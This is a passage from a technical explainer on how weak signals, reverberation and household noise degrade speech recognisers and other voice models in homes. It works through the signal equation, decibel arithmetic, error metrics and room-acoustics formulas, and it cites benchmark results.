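# How reverberation, background noise and weak signals degrade voice models in homes

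## How a voice reaches a microphone in a home

Voice models are machine-learning systems that take recorded speech as input. Some turn speech into text, some identify the talker or the talker's mood, and some hold a conversation. People use them at home through smart speakers, phones and health monitors, where speech changes before it reaches the microphone. It weakens with distance (deamplification), it mixes with its own reflections from walls and furniture (reverberation), and household sounds such as dishes or a running tap cover parts of it (non-speech background noise). Together, these changes make up the environmental distortions of speech.

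Distance, echoes and background noise together still cause many errors in current speech recognisers. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, September 2026) tested 15 leading systems on distant speech. The systems' average word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) was 4.4% on speech from an echo-free chamber and 41.3% when the same voices came from across simulated rooms with strong background sound.

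Suppose someone on a sofa says "turn off the kitchen light" to a smart speaker across the living room while a tap runs in the kitchen. The sound that travels straight to the speaker arrives first, weakened because the wave spreads out on the way. Reflections off the floor, ceiling and coffee table travel farther and arrive about a millisecond later for every extra 34 centimetres. Fainter reflections, which have bounced many times, keep arriving for some tenths of a second and overlap the next syllable. The microphone adds the speech, its reflections and the noise of the tap into a single signal, which the device stores as numbers, typically 16,000 per second. Software converts these numbers into a compact description of the sound, and the model receives only that description.

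### The signal equation

One line of mathematics describes the whole journey:

y = g · (h * s) + n

Here y is the signal at the microphone. The dry speech, s, is the voice as a microphone close to the mouth would record it in a space without reflections. The number g sets the level at which the speech arrives. The room impulse response, h, is what the microphone would record if a perfect click sounded at the talker's position. It has a spike for the direct sound, followed by smaller spikes for the reflections. The noise, n, is everything else that reaches the microphone.

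The asterisk stands for convolution. Speech can be treated as a long row of tiny clicks, each as strong as the speech at that instant. Each click produces its own copy of h, scaled by the click's strength, and the microphone receives the sum of all the copies. For example, suppose the speech has two samples, 1 and 0.5, and the room has a direct sound of 0.8 and one reflection of 0.6 that arrives two samples later. The direct sound contributes 0.8 and 0.4, and the reflection contributes 0.6 and 0.3, so the two samples of speech reach the microphone as four samples, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3.

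The values 0.8 and 0.6 were chosen so that their squares add up to 1, which gives h unit energy. Convolution with h therefore spreads the speech over time but leaves its total energy roughly unchanged, and g alone sets the level. Setting g to 0.5 in the example halves all four samples without changing their pattern.

Textbook versions differ slightly. *Far-Field Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020), a tutorial by Haeb-Umbach, Heymann and colleagues, gives each talker in the room a separate impulse response that includes the level, and adds noise at the end. Writing the level separately as g gives each distortion its own symbol, with g for deamplification, h for reverberation and n for noise. This separation is convenient for analysis, but a person who steps back from a microphone changes both g and h, and distance weakens some frequencies more than others. *VoiceBench* (2024), a test of voice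 assistants, notes that air absorption and reflections weaken the high frequencies of distant speech more. Because g is a single number, any such frequency-dependent loss belongs in h.

The noise term n stands for the noise as it reaches the microphone, including the reflections of sounds such as a running tap. Saini and colleagues model these reflections explicitly by convolving each noise source with its own impulse response. They then add the faint hiss of the device's electronics, at 35 to 40 dB.

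The equation assumes that h stays the same for the whole request. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues note that h changes when the talker moves or even when the room temperature changes, but they defend the assumption because an utterance lasts only a few seconds. When Saini and colleagues simulated a walking talker, average word error rates rose by 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points, depending on the noise, which is small beside the effect of the noise itself. They also compared measured and simulated impulse responses for the same real office, and the average error rates were 29.0% with the measured responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones. This is evidence that a good simulation can replace a measured h, in one office at least, but it does not test the equation against live speech because both versions relied on convolution.

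Because s, h and n are separate in the equation, researchers can record speech once and simulate how it would sound in any number of rooms. Moussa, Hirsch and Riess (2024) build the training recordings for *EnvId*, a method for working out where a recording was made, in this way. They add reverberation by convolution, then noise multiplied by a scale factor. Most test sets that measure environmental distortion are made the same way.

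### Decibels, features and scores

The decibel (dB) is a logarithmic unit for comparing levels. The difference between two levels is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their amplitudes, so halving the amplitude lowers the level by 6 dB and cutting it to a tenth lowers it by 20 dB. For sound in air, 0 dB is a pressure of 20 micropascals, roughly the faintest a person can hear, so a sound at 60 dB has 1,000 times that pressure.

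The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the speech level minus the noise level. Speech at 57 dB over noise at 45 dB has an SNR of 12 dB, or about four times the amplitude of the noise. At 0 dB the two are equally strong. An SNR depends on where and when someone measures it. Saini and colleagues compute theirs at the microphone, after the room has acted on both sounds, because they found that the ratio set at the sources poorly predicts the ratio at the microphone. They also count only the moments that contain speech. If half of a recording is silence, averaging the speech power over the whole recording gives an SNR 3 dB lower.

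Researchers usually measure reverberation by T60, the time a sound takes to fall by 60 dB after its source stops. *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a study of how noise and reverberation affect the detection of Alzheimer's disease from speech, uses four levels of each, from mild to severe. The levels are SNRs of 20, 10, 5 and 0 dB for artificial noise, and T60 values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 seconds for simulated rooms.

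Most models start from a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, rather than from the raw samples. To make one, software cuts the signal into short overlapping frames and computes the strength of each frequency in every frame. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues give typical frame lengths of 25 to 128 milliseconds, with a new frame starting every 10 to 32 milliseconds. Many frequencies can then be pooled into fewer bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, as in human hearing. Taking the logarithm of the energy in each band gives log-mel features. With 80 bands and a new frame every 10 milliseconds, one second of sound becomes about 8,000 numbers.

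Word error rate (WER), the standard score for transcripts, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If "please turn off the kitchen light" is transcribed as "please turn of the kitchen", one word is wrong and one is missing out of six, so the WER is 33%. The score has no upper limit. If a recogniser turns "lights off" into "thank you all for watching", two words are wrong and three are added, so the WER is 250%. Saini and colleagues leave scores above 100% uncapped because they reveal hallucination, which is text in a transcript that nobody spoke. Before counting errors, they convert everything to lower case, remove punctuation and expand contractions, so transcribing "I am" as "I'm" does not count as an error. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, researchers often count characters instead of words.

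Classifiers need a different score because they choose between labels. Accuracy is misleading when one label is rare. If 5 clips in 100 are angry, a program that never reports anger is 95% accurate but useless. The F1 score avoids this by combining precision, the share of detections that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that the classifier finds. It is twice their product divided by their sum. If a recording contains 16 angry clips and a classifier flags 10 clips, 8 of them correctly, its precision is 80%, its recall is 50%, and its F1 score is about 62%.

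### Kinds of voice model

Several kinds of model may handle one request, and environmental distortion can disturb each of them.

- Voice activity detection (VAD) marks which stretches of sound contain speech.
- A wake-word detector scans the sound for one fixed phrase, such as the device's name, and starts the rest of the system when the phrase occurs.
- A recogniser, or automatic speech recognition system, turns speech into text.
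- Speaker identification matches a voice to one of a set of known people.
- An emotion classifier labels a piece of speech as angry, sad, happy or neutral, for example.
- A speech language model feeds sound into a large language model, the kind of network behind text chatbots, and generates a reply.
- A voice agent joins some of these to software that can act, by switching off a light or booking an appointment.

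Voice models often run in a chain, so an early mistake affects every model after it. If voice activity detection (VAD) marks a faint request as silence, the speech recogniser never receives it.

### Where the three-way grouping comes from

The practice of grouping deamplification, reverberation and background noise comes from University of Virginia research on monitoring emotion in homes. Salekin, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Distant Emotion Recognition*, tried to detect happiness, anger and sadness from microphones placed around a room, when nearly all earlier work had assumed a microphone beside the speaker. They recorded 12 people reading scripts aloud in front of seven microphones, placed from half a metre to about six metres away, and attributed the distortion, which grew with distance, to deamplification, reverberation and ambient room noise. The three belong together because the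 direct speech weakens as the speaker moves away, while the reflections and noise stay much the same.

*ARASID*, a related project from the same university by Chen, Ahmed and colleagues on identifying speakers indoors, used the word "realisms" for noise and varying distance. In 2021, *Emotion Recognition Robust to Indoor Environmental Distortions and Non-targeted Emotions*, by Gao, Salekin and colleagues, grouped reverberation, background noise and weak signals as "environmental distortions". Its training data simulated them with level cuts of up to 12 dB, artificial reverberation and 11 kinds of household sound, from cutlery to footsteps. A year later the team built a system to help people caring for a relative with dementia notice their own anger, and installed it in six homes. *Integrating Voice-Based Machine Learning Technology into Complex Home Environments* (Gao, Jabbour and colleagues,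 2022), which describes that system, called the distortions "acoustical realisms".

Their system shows why the set includes only three distortions. It cuts the sound of a room into five-second clips. VAD discards clips without a voice, speaker identification keeps those that contain a registered person, and two further models look for anger and for verbal conflict. VAD is correct to mark a television newsreader as speech, but the later models could mistake an angry character in a drama for an angry caregiver. The team therefore tested VAD against the three distortions alone, and added television sound when it tested speaker identification. It uses its terms less consistently, sometimes counting television dialogue among the acoustical realisms as well.

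Other researchers group the causes differently. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues also list three causes of trouble at a distance, but their third is any interfering sound, including both television and ventilation. *TELEVAL* (2025), a Chinese benchmark for speech language models, divides distortions into acoustic conditions, which include background speech, and signal processing. *Mega-ASR* (2026) lists obstructed speech, device distortion and transmission dropout as well as noise, distance and reverberation, and stresses that they occur together in real use. The Virginia grouping is narrower than any of these, but has the advantage that each member corresponds to one term of the signal equation.

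### Related problems outside the group

Competing speech is speech from anyone other than the user, including a television. In the equation it would be another voice with its own impulse response, added to the first. It is harder to separate from the user's voice than other sounds are, because a model can ignore a running tap by learning what speech sounds like, but this does not help it choose between two people. Television speech is not quiet. *Speech Levels in Various Noise Environments* (Pearsons, Bennett and Fidell, 1977), a study for the US Environmental Protection Agency, measured sound in American homes and found that viewers sitting about three metres from the set chose a volume that averaged 61 dB at the ear. Many test sets use babble, a blend of many voices, as their noise. Babble falls between noise and competing speech because it is made of speech but has few intelligible words,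 and results on it do not carry over directly to dishes and footsteps.

When a smart speaker plays music or reads out an answer, its microphones also pick up that sound as echo. Unlike with other noise, such as a running tap, the device has an exact copy of what it played, so software can estimate how the room changed that copy and subtract the result.

Clipping happens when a signal exceeds the largest value the equipment can store, so the equipment cuts off the peaks. If the limit is 1, a sample of 1.4 becomes 1. No choice of g, h or n describes clipping, because it changes loud samples and not quiet ones. Packet loss happens later, when pieces of the recording go missing between the device and a remote server. Moussa and colleagues also treat lossy compression, which shrinks audio files by discarding detail, as a separate step after the room and the noise have acted. Clipping, packet loss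 and compression can all harm a voice model, but a quieter or better furnished room would not prevent any of them.

### The example room

The running example is a living room 5 m long, 4 m wide and 2.5 m high, with a T60 of 0.5 seconds. The talker's speech has a level of 60 dB one metre from the mouth, counting only direct sound. The microphone is either 0.3 m from the mouth, like a phone in the hand, or 3 m away, like a smart speaker across the room. Household noise reaches it at 50 dB in either position. *Treble10* (2025), a dataset of simulated rooms, describes how direct sound dominates close to the mouth (near-field speech), while reverberation becomes a large part of the mixture several metres away (far-field speech).

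These are ordinary values. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues put the decay time of a typical living room at 0.3 to 0.7 seconds, and building standards use 0.5 seconds as the reference for dwellings. An unfurnished room can take twice as long. Saini and colleagues simulated furnished rooms with an average decay time of 0.6 seconds and an average distance of about 4 m between talker and microphone, so the example is slightly milder than their test.

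Pearsons and colleagues found that conversational speech in quiet surroundings averaged only 55 dB at one metre, against a textbook value of 60 to 65 dB. Part of the gap arises because their figure is A-weighted, meaning that it discounts the low frequencies to which the ear is less sensitive. For casual speech, they found that the unweighted level was typically about 5 dB higher, so an unweighted 60 dB is close to relaxed conversation.

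The noise in the example is somewhat louder than usual, since the indoor background in their homes was about 45 dB. The example is also harsher than real life in that the talker stays at 60 dB, whereas people raised their voices by roughly 0.6 dB for each decibel of background noise above about 48 dB.

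## Deamplification: speech that arrives too weak

Deamplification is a loss of speech level and nothing else. In the signal equation, g becomes smaller while the pattern of the speech stays the same, so a device ought to be able to undo the loss by multiplying the signal by 1/g. Whether this works depends on the noise, because y = g · (h * s) + n gives

y / g = (h * s) + n / g

Amplification after the microphone restores the speech to full strength but raises the noise by the same factor, so it never changes the SNR. If g is 0.1, a loss of 20 dB, the noise ends up with ten times its original amplitude. A level cut is therefore harmless while the speech stays far above every source of noise. Once the speech nears the level of one of them, the noise interferes with it, and amplification cannot fix that.

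### Distance and quiet voices

Sound from a small source in open space spreads over a sphere. At twice the distance, the same energy covers four times the area, so the amplitude halves and the level falls by 6 dB. The loss in dB between two distances is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of their ratio. In the example room, speech that measures 60 dB one metre from the mouth has a direct sound level of 70.5 dB at a phone 0.3 m away and 50.5 dB at a smart speaker 3 m away. Against household noise at 50 dB, the SNR of the direct sound is 20.5 dB at the phone and 0.5 dB at the speaker.

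Direct sound loses 6 dB each time the distance doubles, but the total speech level in a living room falls more slowly because of reflections. These reflections add energy, but the late ones do little to make the words clearer. A soft voice weakens the direct sound and its reflections equally, so speaking quietly comes much closer than moving away to changing only the level. Someone speaking 10 dB more softly than usual from 1 m away delivers as much direct sound as someone speaking normally from 3.2 m, but with a smaller share of reflections.

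### How weak is too weak

Every microphone produces a faint hiss called self-noise, which in phones and smart speakers typically equals a sound of about 30 dB. Digital storage adds another noise floor because the device rounds each sample to the nearest of a fixed number of steps, a process called quantisation. Each extra bit doubles the number of steps, so halving the speech amplitude (a 6 dB cut) reduces the resolution by one bit. After a 12 dB cut, speech that filled a 16-bit range would use only 14 bits, and later amplification would enlarge the rounding errors along with the speech.

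Basu, Pavan and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting ASR performance*, rounded 16-bit Hindi recordings to 12, 10, 8 and 6 bits and ran Hindi recognisers on them. Error rates stayed stable at 12 and 10 bits and rose sharply at 8 bits and below. Rounding to 10 bits does about the same damage as cutting the level by 36 dB, storing the result in 16 bits and turning it up again, so a 12 dB cut, which loses about two bits, leaves a wide margin. The margin is smaller for recordings that were already quiet, because they use fewer of the 16 bits.

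In most homes, weakening speech falls to the level of the room noise long before it reaches the level of the microphone's hiss or the rounding noise from digital storage. If a microphone overloads at 120 dB, a common figure, 16-bit storage puts the rounding noise near 22 dB. Direct speech at 3 m, at 50.5 dB, is then 28 dB above the rounding noise and 20 dB above the microphone's hiss, but only half a decibel above the household noise. A better microphone or more bits would barely help here. They would help more in a silent bedroom, with someone murmuring from the far side.

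*RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), a collection of speech with simulated echoes, includes a test of a speech recogniser on 500 utterances. The word error rate was 7.70% at the original loudness and 8.00% after every utterance was brought to the same loudness, a difference well within the margin of statistical error. Adding white noise after that step, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 to 15 dB, raised the error rate to 30.95%. The experiment shows that ordinary differences in loudness matter little, but it did not test very faint speech.

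### Why a change in gain can still upset a model

Some software depends on the absolute level of the signal, whatever the SNR. The simplest form of VAD compares the energy of each short frame with a fixed threshold and discards the frames below it. This can remove quiet consonants, because the faintest are nearly 30 dB weaker than the strongest vowels. Suppose the vowel in "off" has a level of −20 dB relative to the largest value the device can store, the "f" has −40 dB, and the threshold is −45 dB. After a 12 dB cut, the vowel at −32 dB still passes, but the "f" at −52 dB is discarded as silence. Gain applied before the VAD would save the consonant, as would a threshold that follows the background noise, but gain applied afterwards can't restore it.

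Models that start from log-mel features have a subtler problem. A gain of g multiplies the energy in every frequency band by g², so after the logarithm every feature shifts by the same constant, 2 · log₁₀(g). For a 12 dB cut, g is 0.25 and the constant is −1.2.

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, shows what happens to this constant. The copy of its code on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, works in four steps:

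1. It computes the energy in each mel band and raises any value below 10⁻¹⁰ to that minimum.
2. It takes the base-10 logarithm.
3. It finds the largest value in the clip and raises everything more than 8 units below it to exactly 8 units below.
4. It adds 4 to every value and divides by 4.

Eight units of logarithmic energy equal 80 dB, and Mintlify's *log mel spectrogram*, a documentation page for the same function, describes the third step as a limit on dynamic range. A 12 dB cut shifts the logarithmic energy by −1.2, which becomes −0.3 after the division by 4. Values on the floor shift by the same amount, because the floor moves with the clip's maximum. Only values at the fixed minimum of 10⁻¹⁰ stay where they are. The finished features span at most 2 units, so the cut shifts them by 15% of that maximum range, and the code doesn't remove the shift.

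A network can learn to tolerate such a shift if its training recordings vary enough in level. In 2024, *VoiceBench* used a speech synthesiser to vary the volume of spoken questions put to several voice assistants, most of which used Whisper to encode the sound. Their scores dropped only when the volume was exceptionally low. This is one of the few tests of level alone, since the questions had no added noise, but the assistants are now two years old.

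Other systems remove the shift by normalising each clip. The documentation for Hezar AI, an open-source software library, describes rescaling the waveform to zero mean and unit variance. Normalisation code on Hugging Face works on the log-mel features instead, subtracting each mel band's average over the clip and dividing by its standard deviation. Both methods cancel a pure gain change almost perfectly, so a recording and a copy 12 dB quieter produce nearly the same model input.

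These methods and Whisper's floor are vulnerable to a single loud sound, which can set the reference for the whole clip. Suppose someone speaks for five seconds and a dropped pan clatters for a quarter of a second, 30 dB louder than the speech. The pan fills 5% of the clip but supplies 98% of its energy, so waveform normalisation leaves the speech 17 dB weaker than it would be without the pan. Normalising the log-mel bands works better because the logarithm compresses the outlier. The pan raises a band's average by only 1.5 dB and, if the band's level normally has a standard deviation of 15 dB, increases that standard deviation by about 9%.

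If a falling pan raises a clip's peak level by 30 dB, Whisper's floor, which is set relative to that peak, also rises by 30 dB. Speech above the floor keeps the same values, but the faintest details are lost throughout the clip, even in words spoken well before the pan fell. This matters mainly in quiet rooms, because background noise would often have covered those details. Automatic gain control adjusts the level from moment to moment, so it doesn't rely on a single reference level for the whole clip.

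### Whispering and frail voices

A person who whispers does not vibrate the vocal folds. The voice loses its pitch and consists of breath noise, typically some 20 dB weaker than normal speech. Gain can restore the level but not the missing pitch, because whispering changes s as well as g. (OpenAI's Whisper, despite its name, has no special ability here.)

Whispered speech also resembles background hiss, so a home recogniser that accepts whispers may also transcribe the sound of a fan as words. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several systems on recordings that contained only noise, where the correct transcript is empty. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, two recent recognisers, produced text for 25.2% of the files, and a version of Qwen2-Audio that the team had trained further did so for 35.5%. The team's own model, which is trained to estimate how uncertain the signal is, did so for 4.5%. The team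 assembled the noise set itself to test a behaviour it had trained its model to show, so the gap may be narrower elsewhere, but the other systems' high rates still matter in homes.

Illness and age can make a voice quieter too. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) examined voice commands from people with and without dementia or milder cognitive impairment, and used speech intensity, speaking rate, pauses and pitch to predict how accurately recognisers transcribed them. The link between intensity and accuracy differed only slightly between recognisers. Such a correlation cannot establish that quietness itself caused errors, because frail voices tend to differ from healthy ones in several ways.

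### Distant, emotional and shouted speech in real homes

*BERSting at the Screams* (Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the few datasets of weak speech recorded where it occurs. In it, 98 professional actors recorded themselves at home on their own smartphones, without trying to suppress background noise. Each actor used 19 phone positions, from beside the face to the far side of a wall, with the phone sometimes in a bag, in a pocket or face down on a soft surface. At each position the actor spoke, shouted and screamed a phrase in one of seven emotions. The phrases were nonsense, such as "zebra cats walking on lamps", so that context would not help a recogniser identify the words. The dataset contains 4,526 clips, about 3.75 hours of speech.

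The team then ran five recognisers on the clips. The table shows their WER (%) by distance across all clips and by loudness across all distances.

| Recogniser | Near the body | 1–2 m | Across the room | Outside the room | Not shouted | Shouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper turbo | 22.4 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 45.3 | 23.3 | 37.4 |
| Whisper medium.en | 24.9 | 27.0 | 35.0 | 45.1 | 24.2 | 39.8 |
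| FastConformer | 33.7 | 38.9 | 44.4 | 53.4 | 31.4 | 52.3 |
| QuartzNet | 54.7 | 64.0 | 72.5 | 81.3 | 50.5 | 83.5 |
| Wav2Vec2 | 65.3 | 73.3 | 85.4 | 92.9 | 61.6 | 94.8 |

Every recogniser did worse at each step away from the actor. Level explains only part of this, because the far positions also added reflections and more of the room's noise. The nonsense phrases raised error rates throughout, so that even neutral, unshouted speech next to the body gave a WER of at least 17.3%. But the team also discarded clips in which nobody could make out any speech, which removed the worst cases of deamplification and made the results for the far positions look better. All five recognisers predate 2025 and their absolute error rates are out of date, but the 2026 results of Saini and colleagues still show a gap between near and distant speech.

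The shouted clips cast some doubt on the idea that weak level is the main obstacle. Shouting makes speech arrive louder, but it raised the WER by 14 points for Whisper turbo and by 33 for QuartzNet and Wav2Vec2, more than the WER rose between the body and the far side of the room. Shouting also changes the voice, especially its pitch, and recognisers are trained on little shouted speech. Someone who shouts at a smart speaker from the next room may therefore be recognised less accurately even though the signal is stronger.

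Whisper turbo also did worse on sad speech, with a WER of 39.1% compared with 22.3% on neutral speech. In other experiments, deamplification has hurt the recognition of sadness more than other emotions, but many actors in this dataset played sadness as loud sobbing. Tuttösí and colleagues also tested three emotion classifiers, which performed poorly at every distance. One of them, used without further training, labelled most clips as angry, probably because of the shouting. A classifier that relies on loudness in this way will confuse a calm person beside the phone with an angry one far away. The team compared the classifiers' labels with the emotions the actors meant to express, without checking whether listeners heard the same emotions.

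Newer speech language models seem to depend less on loudness. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) adjusted clips of acted emotion to the same loudness and measured how well a simple classifier could recover the emotion from the models' internal states. The classifier's accuracy changed by no more than about 3 percentage points. According to the study, the models' front ends may already normalise gain, in which case the adjustment never reached the network. The adjustment also preserved the rise and fall of energy within each clip, which accounts for much of the difference between an angry sentence and a sad one.

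### High-frequency loss and clipping

Air absorbs little high-frequency sound in a living room, only about 0.3 dB over 3 m even at 8,000 Hz. Soft furnishings absorb more from the reflections, and the loss is greater still when the talker turns away from the microphone, because the mouth sends high frequencies mostly forwards. These losses may do little harm to speech recognisers by themselves. When Basu and colleagues removed everything above 3,400 Hz from their Hindi recordings, accuracy stayed close to the level for the originals.

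Some benchmarks nevertheless simulate distance only by weakening high frequencies. *VoiceBench* simulates "far-field" speech with a low-pass filter, which weakens the frequencies above a chosen point. *VocalBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a test of 12 spoken-dialogue models, uses the same method and reports detailed results for a filter at 400 Hz. That is more like listening through a wall than across a living room, since most of what distinguishes consonants lies above 400 Hz. With this filter, GLM-4-Voice kept 41% of its clean score and Qwen2.5-Omni kept 95%. These figures measure tolerance of muffled speech, so they don't show how well the models handle speech weakened by distance.

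Too much gain causes the opposite problem, clipping. A fixed gain that suits a talker at 3 m is 20 dB too high for the same person at 0.3 m, and the peaks of the nearby voice may exceed what the device can store. Amplifying a whole recording to make its faint words louder can also clip a loud clatter.

Liu and colleagues also clipped speech at a threshold of 0.0001. If the threshold is a fraction of full scale, it leaves only about three 16-bit steps on either side of zero and puts the loudest peak 80 dB below the maximum. Unless the team amplified the clips afterwards, the speech was extremely faint as well as distorted. VocalNet-8B and Kimi-Audio lost nothing, while Freeze-Omni kept 53% of its clean score. The test cannot show whether a model failed because of the distortion or the low level.

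### The shortage of tests of level alone

Few researchers have tested the effect of a lower speech level by itself, and some standard procedures remove that effect. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) added noise or reverberation to recordings and then scaled each clip back to its original level. This suits a study of noise and reverberation, but it means the recognisers are never tested on weak signals.

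Other benchmarks come closer. *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026), which tests recognisers for Amharic under telephone conditions, includes recordings from a distant or low-volume microphone, but this category does not separate low volume from the other effects of distance. *VocalGrad* (2026) tests whether audio language models can tell if a sound grows louder or softer. With one wording of the question, accuracy was 50.1%, no better than guessing. However, a model could fail this test and still transcribe quiet speech well.

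Researchers could easily run the missing experiment by taking clean speech and lowering it in steps of 6 dB until it is nearly silent, once with the background noise falling along with the speech and once with the noise held constant. The first series would isolate sensitivity to gain, and any further loss of accuracy in the second would come from the falling SNR. Judging by the *VoiceBench* and *RIR-Mega-Speech* results, most recognisers would probably stay accurate through much of the first series and get worse in the second as the speech level approached the noise level.

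## Reverberation: speech mixed with its own reflections

Turning up the volume can help with weak speech in a quiet room, but neither that nor talking louder helps with reverberation, because both raise the speech and its reflections by the same factor. The only remedies are to remove the reflections with software, change the room, or move closer to the microphone.

### The three parts of an impulse response

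Suppose the talker in the example room stands 3 m from the smart speaker, with mouth and microphone both 1.2 m above the floor. The direct sound reaches the microphone after 8.7 milliseconds. The reflection from the floor travels 3.84 m and arrives 2.4 milliseconds later. It is one of the early reflections, which differ slightly in tone because carpets and curtains absorb some frequencies more than others.

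As the sound keeps bouncing, the number of reflections arriving per millisecond grows with the square of the time since the sound left the mouth. In a 50 m³ room, it is about one at 10 milliseconds and about 25 at 50 milliseconds. Eventually the reflections are so dense that the impulse response h looks like steadily fading random noise. This part of h is the late tail.

The border between early and late reflections is a convention. *Dependence on Early and Late Reverberation of Single-Channel Speaker Distance Estimation* (Neri, Politis and Virtanen, 2026) puts it at the moment when reflections become as dense as in random noise, which came after 183 milliseconds in one simulated room. Speech researchers more often use a fixed 50 milliseconds after the direct sound, because reflections that arrive within that time tend to reinforce the words.

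A distinct echo is a single reflection strong and late enough for a listener to hear it as a repeat, like a shout returning from a cliff. For speech, the delay usually has to exceed about 50 milliseconds, or 17 m of extra travel. No single bounce in the example room adds more than 10 m, so the reflections there blur together as reverberation instead of being heard as echoes.

### How reverberation differs from noise

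Methods that work against steady noise do little against reverberation, and Beeston (2015), in *Perceptual compensation for reverberation in human listeners and machines*, gives one reason. Steady noise, such as a running tap, sounds much the same whether or not anyone is talking, so software can measure it while the talker pauses and subtract that estimate from the speech. Reverberation is absent before the talker begins, and in a later pause software can measure only the dying tail of the last word, which is little help in estimating the tail of the next one.

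*How Much to Dereverberate?* (Venkatesh, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty mathematically. Reverberation is a convolution of the speech, so the unwanted part of the signal correlates with the wanted part. The tail also has the pitch and tone of the talker's voice, so a program that has learned to keep speech and remove everything else may keep the tail too.

### Three measures and their formulas

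All three standard measures of reverberation come from the energy of h, which is the sum of its squared values. For T60, researchers compute the energy that remains after each moment t:

E(t) = sum of h² from t to the end

T60 is the time this curve takes to fall by 60 dB, to a millionth of its starting value. Background noise usually masks the last part of the decay, so researchers fit a straight line to an earlier part and extend it. *RIR-Mega-Speech* fits the line between −5 and −35 dB.

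The direct-to-reverberant ratio compares the direct sound with everything after it:

DRR = 10 · log₁₀ (energy of the direct sound / energy of all reflections)

In practice the "direct sound" is whatever arrives within about 2.5 milliseconds of the main peak. C50, also called clarity, counts the early reflections on the side of the speech:

C50 = 10 · log₁₀ (energy in the first 50 milliseconds / energy after that)

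DRR and C50 both count time from the arrival of the direct sound, and each equals 0 dB when the two energies it compares are equal. T60 is roughly the same throughout a room, but DRR and C50 change whenever the talker or the microphone moves.

### The example room worked through

A formula that the physicist Wallace Sabine developed around 1900 links T60 to the volume V of a room and its total absorption A:

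T60 = 0.161 · V / A

A 50 m³ room with a reverberation time of 0.5 seconds has an absorption area A of 16.1 m². Its walls, floor, ceiling and furniture together absorb as much sound as 16 m² of open window would let out. Averaged over the room's 85 m² of bare surface, that is about 19% of the sound that strikes it.

Direct sound weakens with distance, while reflected sound, after many bounces, has about the same level everywhere. The two are equal at the critical distance:

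r = √(A / 16π) = 0.57 m

At any other distance d, the direct-to-reverberant ratio is 20 · log₁₀(r / d). This is 5.5 dB for the phone at 0.3 m and −14.5 dB for the smart speaker at 3 m, so the smart speaker receives about 28 times as much reflected energy as direct energy.

C50 compares the energy that arrives within the first 0.05 seconds with the energy that arrives later, in decibels. In a steady decay, the share of the reflected energy that arrives after a time t is 10^(−6t/T60). With a T60 of 0.5 seconds, a quarter of the reflected energy arrives after 0.05 seconds. The ratio of early to late reflected energy is therefore three to one, or 4.8 dB, and including the direct sound raises C50 slightly to 4.9 dB. If removing the carpet, curtains and sofa raises T60 to 1 second, half of the reflected energy arrives late and C50 drops to about 0 dB.

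| Microphone | T60 | Direct-to-reverberant ratio | C50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, 0.3 m | 0.5 s | 5.5 dB | 12.3 dB |
| Smart speaker, 3 m | 0.5 s | −14.5 dB | 4.9 dB |
| Phone, 0.3 m | 1 s | 2.5 dB | 6.6 dB |
| Smart speaker, 3 m | 1 s | −17.5 dB | 0.1 dB |

These figures assume that the talker radiates sound equally in all directions, that the reflected sound is spread evenly through the room, and that it decays exponentially from the moment the direct sound arrives. Real talkers send more sound forwards, which improves the direct-to-reverberant ratio by perhaps 3 dB when they face the microphone and worsens it when they turn away. Below about 200 Hz, a room this small has a few separate resonances, so the formulas no longer describe it well.

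Even so, the results are realistic. Saini and colleagues simulated furnished rooms in much more physical detail, and C50 in those rooms averaged 5.3 dB, ranging from −7.8 to 19.6 dB.

### How a vowel fills the gap after it

When someone says "turn off the kitchen light", their tongue blocks the air at the start of the "tch" in "kitchen", leaving a near-silence of typically 50 to 100 milliseconds before the burst of hiss. That gap helps a listener or a recogniser identify the consonant.

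While the talker holds the "i", reflections build up until the sound at the smart speaker reaches about 65 dB, nearly all of it reflected. When the tongue closes, the direct sound stops at once but the reflections continue. With a T60 of 0.5 seconds, they fade by 1.2 dB every 10 milliseconds, so 60 milliseconds into the closure they are at 58 dB, only 7 dB below the vowel. At the phone, the level drops by 14 dB over the same 60 milliseconds because the vowel there was mostly direct sound. With a T60 of 1 second, the drop at the smart speaker would be less than 4 dB. The remaining reflections make the burst that follows harder to detect.

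Reverberation also obscures weak consonants that have no silent gap before them. If the "f" in "off" is 20 dB weaker than the vowel before it, the vowel's tail takes about 170 milliseconds to fall to the same level, and the "f" is usually over by then. The "f" may still be distinguishable because most of its energy is at higher frequencies than the vowel's.

In a room where sound takes half a second to fade by 60 dB, each sound leaves a streak on the spectrogram that takes 50 columns to fade that much, if there is a new column every 10 milliseconds. Onsets stay fairly sharp, since nothing arrives before the direct sound, but endings blur and the pale gaps between sounds darken. When the voice's pitch glides, the old pitch lingers and thickens the harmonic lines. Normalising by subtracting each band's average over a clip cancels a change in gain and removes much of the colouring from early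 reflections, but it does not remove the late tail, which spreads each sound over dozens of columns.

The consonants most at risk are "p", "t" and "k". Beeston cites a count of American English conversation in which they make up 10.7% of speech sounds, and notes that they are especially fragile after an "s". The reflected "s" fills the gap before the "t" in "stir", so the word sounds like "sir". Listeners usually mistake one consonant of this kind for another. *RIR-Mega-Speech* reports similar errors from a listening check of eight of Whisper's worst transcripts, in which "bat" became "bad" and short words such as "the" and "to" disappeared.

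### Reflections that help

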